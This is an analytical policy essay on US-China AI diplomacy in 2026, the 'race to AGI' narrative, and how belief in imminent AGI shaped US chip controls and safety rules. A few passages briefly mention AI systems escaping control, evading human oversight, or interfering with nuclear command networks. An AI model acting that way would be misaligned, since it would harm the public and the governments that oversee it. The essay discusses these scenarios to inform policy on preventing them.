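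The last two come from television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed only that minimum guardrails would be good and "didn't get into the definition", as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told other leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent made a more specific claim the day after the summit, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a drone choosing a target. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without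 a human being involved, which would still allow almost everything a general would want to delegate to AI.

If the broader version is correct, the United States promised Xi something close to the ban on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping. The narrower version is therefore more likely, and Bessent doesn't run the Pentagon in any case.

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, doesn't mention guardrails or military AI. It quotes Xi as calling for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, and reports that Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Chinese accounts of summits often leave out what the other side most wants to publicize, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent invented the agreement. But unless one of the governments publishes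 a text, China can deny having promised anything.

### Has the dialogue met?

No formal session had been publicly reported by early December, although one may have taken place in private. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the work had "begun", but only "by establishing" the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the session was still to come.

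Both September accounts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count an earlier conversation, probably the one in New York, as the first. By that loose standard, the leaders' talk in Shenzhen might count as the second.

When officials do meet to compare testing methods, the Americans may have little they can share, because the government has classified the tests it uses under the June order and its testing center has been unstable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation needs institutions on both sides that can evaluate models, agree on risk thresholds and speak with authority. It estimates that the process will take at least one or two years, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse and perhaps addressing loss of control later.

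### How an incident channel works

An incident channel consists of named officials, a secure connection between them, and an understanding about when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) mentions comparisons with that "red telephone", which was actually a teletype machine.

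A warning about an AI incident would have to go through several steps:

1. A company or agency notices that a model has done something dangerous abroad.
2. Its government hears about it and decides to tell the other country.
3. The other government receives the message and judges whether it is true.
4. It holds back from retaliating, and perhaps the two work together to stop the model.

Talks could matter most in a case like the one US and Chinese security experts have described, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

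A simple calculation shows how much a warning would help. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI system inside such a network, and think it equally likely to be an attack or an accident. After a real accident, Beijing would warn them 90% of the time. After an attack, Beijing might send a false warning to gain time. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Chance that an attacker sends a false warning | Chance of an attack if a warning arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
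|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If false warnings are rare, a warning lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 10%. If an attacker would lie as readily as an innocent government would tell the truth, a warning sent over the channel doesn't change that estimate. A government could make its warning more believable by explaining how to shut the intruder out, which an attacker would not want to do, but the explanation might reveal how the government's own systems work.

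The last column shows a less obvious problem. Once officials trust the channel, silence looks like guilt, even if the other government hasn't noticed the accident. A government could easily miss one, because private companies build the models, and Trump's June order doesn't require American companies to report incidents.

The governments haven't publicly settled most of these details. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also won't help if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries still hadn't finished a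 memorandum on crisis communication in September, when they agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible".

A channel between the two governments could at best keep an accident from turning into a war. It would not stop a model from escaping, repair the damage or slow research. Neither government would be likely to use it to announce that one of its companies had started an intelligence explosion, because its rival would then know when to consider sabotage.

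### Shared alarm, or cheap promises?

The optimistic reading is that shared alarm about AI got the two governments talking again. The timing supports this, since the talks had lapsed until Mythos showed what a model could do to banks and power grids. Chinese officials seem to have been worried too. Just before the May summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and listed them beside climate change as a challenge the two countries share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

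Skeptics can reply that neither government has given up anything. Lonergan, who is fairly sympathetic to the talks, writes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between the two. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, seemed anxious to keep them that way. According to Stan, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

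The two countries also kept competing throughout the talks. The Commerce Department issued its new limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterward that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps, who had earlier argued for a faster and more open race, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much as a way to compete that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

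The promises can be useful even though, as skeptics say, they required little of either government. The Soviet hotline didn't limit warheads, but both countries kept it because neither wanted a war by mistake. A government determined to win a race to AGI has the same reason to want a channel, because a war could make it lose the race. The talks are therefore only weak evidence of caution about AI itself. Rivalry didn't stop the two governments from talking, but neither has publicly offered the other a limit on training or a delay in releasing models, which are the kinds of cooperation that the racing argument rules out.

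The talks are also weak evidence about the effect of belief in imminent AGI. Tsinghua CISS does link its hopes for the dialogue to the fact that the heads of leading AI companies in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. But Bessent's stated reasons for the talks were hackers, terrorists and misunderstandings between governments, which would also worry someone who thought AGI was decades away.

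A real limit would probably require a bargain. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested Washington consider loosening the chip controls in return for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would rather keep export controls out of the talks, so that technical experts can exchange information without having to negotiate.

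Paul Triolo, a consultant, fears that tightening the controls will antagonize China and make safety talks harder. The November chip rule was a small test of this. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for closer coordination on AI. But Xi also wanted to keep the trade truce, so his willingness to attend a summit is weak evidence of how candid Chinese engineers would be in a technical meeting.

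## AI safety advocates, industry and the argument from China

Talks with China are difficult partly because many people in Washington think the two countries are racing to AGI. Some critics say that people worried about an AI catastrophe helped spread this idea, even though anyone who fears losing control of AI has an obvious reason to want less haste. Several officials behind the chip controls had worked at a research center funded by a safety-minded charity. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic presents safety as its mission, has also argued that democracies need to get to powerful AI first.

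### The case against the race story

The fullest version of this criticism is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu presented its argument to general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, using newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony, grants and career histories, along with the views of China specialists. The story has three periods:

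- From 2017, when China published its national AI plan, American technology companies cited Chinese competition to resist regulation. Defense contractors cited it to win more military spending on AI.
- Under Biden, the government tried to hold China back. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior officials worried more about AGI, and the idea spread that it would come soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance.
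- Under Trump, officials kept talking about a race but used it to justify deregulation and selling American technology abroad.

Liu accepts that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it, but concludes that Silicon Valley has overstated it.

Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which the charity also funds. These ties would be a motive to treat the charity leniently, but the article names two of the charity's grantees among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

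The evidence shows who made the argument and when, but not whether officials would have acted differently without hearing it. Biden's first chip controls came out nearly two months before ChatGPT, so the belief in imminent AGI that spread after ChatGPT can't have caused them. The article also wrongly says those controls covered model weights, which the government did not restrict until January 2025. Its most striking evidence about the Biden team's motives is Axios's paraphrase of unnamed officials.

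By contrast, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the story largely to governments and policy commentators. The two explanations overlap because the same people often worked in both industry and government. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an official body that in 2021 called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

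### Careers, grants and influence

Jason Matheny links most of the organizations in this section. He studied existential risk at Oxford, was the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House, and then took over RAND. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and one of its main aims is to prevent global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy and Matheny both have close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

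CSET researchers were arguing for controls on chips before Biden took office. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an April 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, "Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips". Also in 2020, in CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Ben Buchanan argued that competition in AI depends mainly on data, algorithms and computing power, and that computing power deserved more attention. He also warned that talk of an arms race often went beyond what the technology could do.

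Khan, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET alumnus, then joined the White House and helped create the chip controls. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny approached Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls, about chips. Several former officials credited Chhabra's bureaucratic skill with getting the policy through. This is good evidence of influence, because people who had published the idea took government jobs and carried it out.

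The grants are much weaker evidence, because money given in 2023 can't explain export controls issued in 2022. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary that repeats *Politico*'s figures. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million, for policy training and research. Matheny could decide how to spend all of this money.

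Safety funding could have affected Biden's 2023 executive order. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relays *Politico*'s report that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. If *Politico* is right, this is one of the best-documented cases of safety funding influencing federal policy, and the resulting order made companies report their largest training runs, a requirement that fits caution better than racing.

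Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Liu does not trace any particular measure to these specialists. Shared funding can help people get hired and meet each other, but it doesn't show that a funder told them what to do. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

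Denying China chips makes sense to anyone who expects AI to matter in war and espionage, so even the influence of CSET's alumni doesn't show that fear of catastrophe motivated the controls. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, argues in The Cairo Review that safety researchers first thought of limiting compute as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that the target narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. By his account, the idea came from safety advocates, but its use against China owed as much to officials who were already looking for technological "choke points".

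### Two essays for a democratic lead

In 2024, two widely read essays argued that democracies should win the race and then use their lead to make a deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the main passages of both.

The first, published in June, was *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that if AI then began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could decide everything, including whether nuclear deterrence still worked. To stay ahead of China, he wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electrical power. Under his plan, once an American victory was certain, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would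 share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

In October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering other countries a share of the benefits if they supported democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

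Triolo quotes Amodei warning in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". But in July 2023, Abiri reports, Amodei told the Senate that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The change is understandable if Amodei had come to think that nobody could prevent a race, but Triolo replies that the dangers Amodei described in 2017 had become more pressing.

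Both plans depend on China waiting while it loses the race. Triolo thinks that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes those companies' chips. Like the general argument for racing, both plans also assume that the winner can control the AI it builds.

Both essays were published after the 2022 chip controls, so neither can explain them. The essays came out shortly before the congressional commission's Manhattan Project proposal and Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so they could have influenced both, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

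### What safety advocates wanted

The best defense of safety advocates who supported the chip controls is that some saw them as a way to buy time. Some officials seem to have thought so too. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a "second agenda: arms control". If the Chinese military couldn't get the chips, it might build AI weapons more slowly, leaving time to work out rules. The article appeared in May 2023, before officials had years of hindsight to improve their reasons. But the rules were mostly for weapons, so the article only partly supports the idea that the controls were meant to make AGI safe.

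Many other advocates opposed racing outright. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI was not an arms race. Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's co-authors, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human*, a campaign essay, attributes the corporate rush to build AGI to the potential profits from selling one product in every industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh also studies the risks of frontier AI, so the dispute over the race story is partly among people who worry about those risks.

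Critics on the other side thought the same Biden officials were far too worried about safety. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* says that safety "always came first" and that the team was slow to write policies to secure an American lead. That is an exaggeration, since the chip controls came a year before Biden's main safety order.

Some safety-minded people seem to have helped turn a general rivalry with China into a contest over compute and, later, AGI. They were only part of the safety movement, and the rivalry predated them. Advocates who thought an American lead could make AI safer had more influence on federal policy than those who thought a race would make it dangerous, probably because their advice suited officials who already wanted to stay ahead.

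### China as an argument against regulation

Companies were using the argument from China well before the Biden administration. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Abiri reports that in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of personal data included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese companies.

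In 2024 the argument became part of a major fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the industry, including OpenAI, fighting even this narrow measure. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

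The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. The warning about China may have helped the bill's opponents, but the veto is poor evidence that the warning decided the outcome.

The argument from China was also weak against a bill like this one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at about ten times China's, with the gap growing. If a safety rule used up a tenth of all American compute, which is far more than testing would need, the United States would still have nine times as much as China. A long delay would be more serious, because the Commerce Department estimated that the best Chinese model was only about eight months behind. The argument therefore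 has some force against a long pause by the United States alone, but very little against ordinary testing.

Companies have since spent more on making the argument. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentions China more than 30 times, to support proposals ranging from data centers to looser copyright rules for training data. That year a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race while opposing state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

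Some of these people may believe what they say, and it is hard to divide them into supporters of racing and supporters of caution. Alexandr Wang, whose company sold AI services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, saying "America Must Win the AI War." Less than two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against an AGI Manhattan Project.

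Companies also use the argument from China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says the US must withhold chips from China to beat it, while Nvidia says the US must sell them there. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an exaggeration, since warnings about China failed to save the ban on state AI laws.

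### Is China racing to AGI?

People who talk about an AI race don't always mean a race to AGI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also lists research breakthroughs and control of technical standards among the goals, and China is clearly competing for those. In that sense Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, is right to describe a barely controlled race between two superpowers. But the argument for racing depends on China trying to reach AGI first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions that premise.

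The table lists the main evidence, most of it from Liu. Xi's remarks are from Abiri, Alibaba's aim is from Amadori and colleagues, and the compute estimate is from Astral Codex Ten.

| Evidence | For a race to AGI | Against |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | The 2026 five-year plan says China will explore paths to "general artificial intelligence" | The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence |
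| Official statements | Xi calls AI a "strategic technology" and wants China to hold the "high ground" in it | China's top planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet |
| Companies | DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI; Alibaba calls it the main objective | Zhipu raised about $2 billion; Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI |
| Compute | Xi wants China to master advanced chips | The government has not pooled compute for AGI, and China has about a tenth as much as the United States |

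Chinese companies provide the strongest evidence for a race. They don't need orders from Beijing to build AGI, and the government could step in quickly if one of them came close to building it. A Chinese company also doesn't have to raise as much money as OpenAI if it can learn from what American companies have already done.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, adds that China has an incentive to slow everyone else down while it speeds up, because it is behind in models and hardware. The institute expects China to break any treaty, while American law would require the United States to comply. This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can check. It is weaker as evidence about AGI, because a country that trailed in any important technology would have the same incentive.

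The five-year plan is also weaker evidence than it seems in English translation. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that matches people at everything. Liu also reads the plan's promise only to "explore" AGI as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any one approach.

China's use of its chips is better evidence of its priorities than anyone's statements, because it has so few good chips. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* describes Huawei's best chip at the time as having slightly worse specifications than an H100, and Huawei as probably stuck with an older manufacturing process. Beijing has encouraged companies of all sizes to use AI across the economy, partly to cope with an aging population, rather than concentrating its compute on a few developers.

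But Chinese developers' priorities may be a result of the American controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for these developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, their priorities could change once Huawei can make enough good chips.

Their views about AGI could also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. Some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. Advisers who have watched AI improve since then may be less doubtful.

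On the public evidence, several Chinese companies want AGI, but their government is not racing to get it first. Rendall and colleagues say it is not doing so "yet", and American policy could help start such a race. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump's AI Action Plan came out, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

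## Belief in imminent AGI compared with other motives

To explain American policy, what officials believed matters more than what Beijing intended. Most of the policies had several possible motives. An official who restricts chip exports may expect AGI in three years, distrust China, or both. Four tests help to decide when the belief deserves credit for a policy:

1. Timing: the policy's authors already held the belief when they made the policy.
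2. Stated reasons: they gave the belief as a reason, ideally in private.
3. Rival motives: their other motives would not have been enough.
4. Contrast: officials without the belief acted differently in the same position.

The timing test rules out any policy that came before the belief, because the belief can't have caused it. The other tests only make the belief's influence more or less likely. Officials may leave AGI out of a public justification because it sounds far-fetched, so their silence is weak evidence. The test of rival motives can also be too strict. If a few believers had to persuade colleagues who cared only about China, rivalry would look like a sufficient explanation, even though the policy wouldn't have happened without the believers.

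The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of how likely the belief is to have made a difference. The chip controls have two rows because the evidence for January 2025 differs from the evidence for 2022.

| Policy | Racing effect | Cautious effect | Documented belief | Sufficient rival motive | Confidence that the belief mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Large | None directly | In very powerful AI, with no date for AGI | Yes: rivalry with China | Low to medium |
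| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Little | Reports on large training runs | Hints in the text | Partly: fear of misuse | Medium |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Faster military adoption | Voluntary tests | Yes, for an adviser who worked on it | For adoption, yes; for tests of autonomous behavior, no | Low for adoption, medium for the tests |
| Proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, November 2024 | None, as Congress didn't act | None | AGI was the stated goal, with no date | Yes: rivalry with China | Medium |
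| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Large on paper | Some, through the control on model weights | Partly | Doubtful | Medium |
| Biden's data center order, January 2025 | Some | Agreements on evaluating models | Hints in the text | Yes: rivalry and industry demand | Low |
| AISI becomes CAISI, June 2025 | Little | Negative, as its mandate narrowed | None | Yes: dislike of regulation | Low |
| Pentagon awards, July 2025 | Small | None | None | Yes: ordinary procurement | Very low |
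| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | None | Large if it passed | Yes, in the text | Partly: distrust of technology companies | Medium to high |
| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | None | Small | None | Yes: fear of hacking | Low |
| Talks with China, 2024–2026 | Little | Small | None | Yes: fear of hackers and accidental war | Low |

Congress never acted on the two measures that refer most plainly to AGI or superintelligence. Every measure that took effect had at least one other motive behind it. This may be because belief in imminent AGI had little influence in Washington. But the record would look much the same if people who held that belief had used other arguments to win allies, as they had good reason to do.

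### The hardest entries

The 2022 chip controls are hard to classify because the officials behind them held a view close to, but short of, belief in imminent AGI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that the controls are more about advanced AI than about chips. Neither explanation depends on when AGI will arrive. Brookings places the turn to superintelligence after ChatGPT.

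There is some evidence that officials were thinking about AGI earlier. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, organized a Situation Room simulation of an AI race with China, and the possible outcomes included the arrival of AGI. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, an automated summary of news coverage, reports that the results are classified. Governments simulate wars they don't expect, so the exercise suggests that Sullivan took AGI seriously, but not that he thought it was near.

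Sullivan's later remarks also leave his motive unclear. In January 2026 he and Tal Feldman wrote that much of export policy depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long time. Yet Sullivan called Trump's decision to sell the H200 chip to China "nuts" even though that question was unsettled. He may have been hedging against the danger of superintelligence, or rivalry with China may have been enough reason for him to oppose the sale.

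Belief in imminent AGI is more likely to have influenced the AI Diffusion Rule. In *America's plan to control global AI*, published on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes the rule as a set of bets, including that AGI was close enough to turn a short lead into a lasting one. Farrell thinks this probably explains why an unnamed official said American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and "every minute counts". The official also had only days left in office, which may be another reason for the urgency. Gregory Allen, who supported the rule, told Time that OpenAI's o3 model had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner.

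Rivalry with China explains the Diffusion Rule less easily than it explains the 2022 controls, because the rule capped sales to many countries that were not rivals and angered Nvidia. Officials could still have wanted those caps to prevent smuggling into China, so the entry stays at medium.

The main alternative explanation for Biden's 2023 order is a general taste for regulation. Dean Ball, who largely wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, told Thompson in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that the people who wrote the order were putting up "scaffolding" for rules that would have come in a second term. He also thinks people sometimes exaggerate how much they regulated. Officials used to regulating banks and drug companies might have wanted reports on large training runs without expecting AGI, but they would have had less reason to ask whether a model could evade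 human control.

### The contrast between administrations

The US administration that left office in January 2025 had an AI adviser who expected AGI within a few years. The next administration's AI adviser soon mocked such forecasts. If nothing else had changed, this difference in belief would explain any difference in policy.

Trump's officials backed data centers at least as eagerly as Biden's, and they signed the Pentagon's contracts with frontier companies. Belief in imminent AGI is therefore a weak explanation for either policy. The differences in detail between the two administrations may also have other causes. Ball told Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he played down federal land partly because land wasn't what limited construction. He also disliked making the government a landlord that could write whatever terms it wanted into a lease, an objection that would apply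 to any building, not only data centers.

Trump's officials loosened chip sales and dropped the requirement to report training runs, so belief in imminent AGI may explain Biden's chip limits and safety duties better than other motives do. Ball's account supports this. He told Thompson that Biden's team was racing toward "some big model, after which everything is different", with a "Manhattan Project kind of vibe". Ball and his colleagues in Trump's White House cared more about getting businesses and agencies to use AI. Ball joined in April 2025 and hadn't worked with Biden's team, but his account fits each team's chip policy.

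Beliefs about AGI varied within each administration. According to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Vice President JD Vance had mentioned the AI 2027 scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing to AGI, took a senior job in Trump's State Department. Some officials' doubts were also narrower than they sounded. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argues that people who call imminent AGI disproved often mean only AGI within a very short period, but still want policy to assume that it is decades away. The more the two administrations' beliefs overlapped, the less their similar data center policies can show about whether belief in imminent AGI affected policy.

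The Trump administration's later decisions are a bigger problem for the contrast. In 2026 it set up pre-release testing and restricted China's use of chips in foreign data centers, though its AGI doubters had given no public sign of changing their minds. Fear of hacking and a scandal at Nvidia were apparently enough to revive the kinds of policy that belief in imminent AGI was supposed to explain.

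### What else changed

The administrations also differed in party, donors and staff, and they were dealing with different AI.

Party explains what happened to the safety duties fairly well, since Republicans usually want less regulation, but it doesn't explain the chip sales. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered Biden's controls and that Republicans wanted more. If party were the only motive, Trump would probably have tightened them.

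The influence of donors and business allies fits the chip reversal better than belief in imminent AGI does. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the return of H20 sales to personal lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Former officials from Trump's first term objected in a letter to the commerce secretary. But donors didn't all want the same thing, as Helberg, whom the article names as a top Trump donor, had voted for the proposal to race to AGI.

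Staff influence depended partly on how each White House worked. Ball says White House staff heavily influenced Biden's chip controls, whereas Trump's White House generally let the Commerce Department write its own rules. He had heard that the White House science office had about 150 people under Biden, and says it had perhaps 25 or 30 when he left in August 2025. A small group of determined advisers could therefore probably do more under Biden than under Trump, whatever Trump's advisers thought about AGI.

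AI progress is the hardest factor to separate from belief, because it changes what officials believe. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, the administration was considering the kind of review its officials had mocked.

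Progress could also make officials more relaxed. The cheap model DeepSeek released in January 2025 gave them a reason to doubt the chip controls, whatever they thought about AGI. In February 2026, two months before Mythos appeared, Brookings argued that AI had reached a plateau and that looser controls therefore made sense.

### Rivalry, money and habit

Rivalry with China is the best alternative explanation for most of the racing policies, and it predates the talk of AGI. Phenomenal World recounts that Trump's 2017 security strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, and that the defense act for fiscal 2019 barred agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why the government began restricting AI chips by their processing power in 2022, whereas a belief in the importance of compute does.

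Rivalry with China also does not determine how the US competes. Biden's team withheld chips to beat China, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted to sell them for the same reason. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) shows that Sacks was still promoting the race five months after he dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff to AGI.

Commercial interest accounts for much of the support for data centers and for the sales of H20 and H200 chips. It can't account for Biden's controls, which Nvidia opposed. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that lobbying hadn't overcome the growing agreement between the parties on chips. This was too optimistic, since Trump announced the H200 sales that December. Buchanan discloses that he advises several companies, including Anthropic, which supports the controls.

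Companies also adjust to the political mood. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware when the administration asked for advice in March 2025. By September, after officials had changed course, industry leaders openly stressed the need to sell American technology abroad.

Bureaucratic habit better explains why policies last than why they begin. Refusing to sell advanced technology to adversaries is a Cold War practice, and the Commerce Department already had a licensing system. Congress also kept the testing center's budget almost flat under both presidents. But Buchanan and his colleagues needed nearly two years to get the first chip controls through the government. Farrell adds that the bureau in charge of the controls was understaffed and had poor information systems. Habit alone is unlikely to have led it to propose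 a rule covering the whole world.

### What voters wanted

Public demand could explain some caution, because most polls in 2026 found that Americans preferred rules to speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey that mentioned the risk of losing the lead to China. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked about standards that might slow AI down. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a Fox News poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers a *Politico* poll with a closer result.

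Two other large polls did not ask people to choose (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026; Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

| Source and month in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz, April | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China may take the lead? | A majority in favor |
| Balara, May | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
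| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |
| Goddard, September | Americans | Is it acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |
| Labow, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
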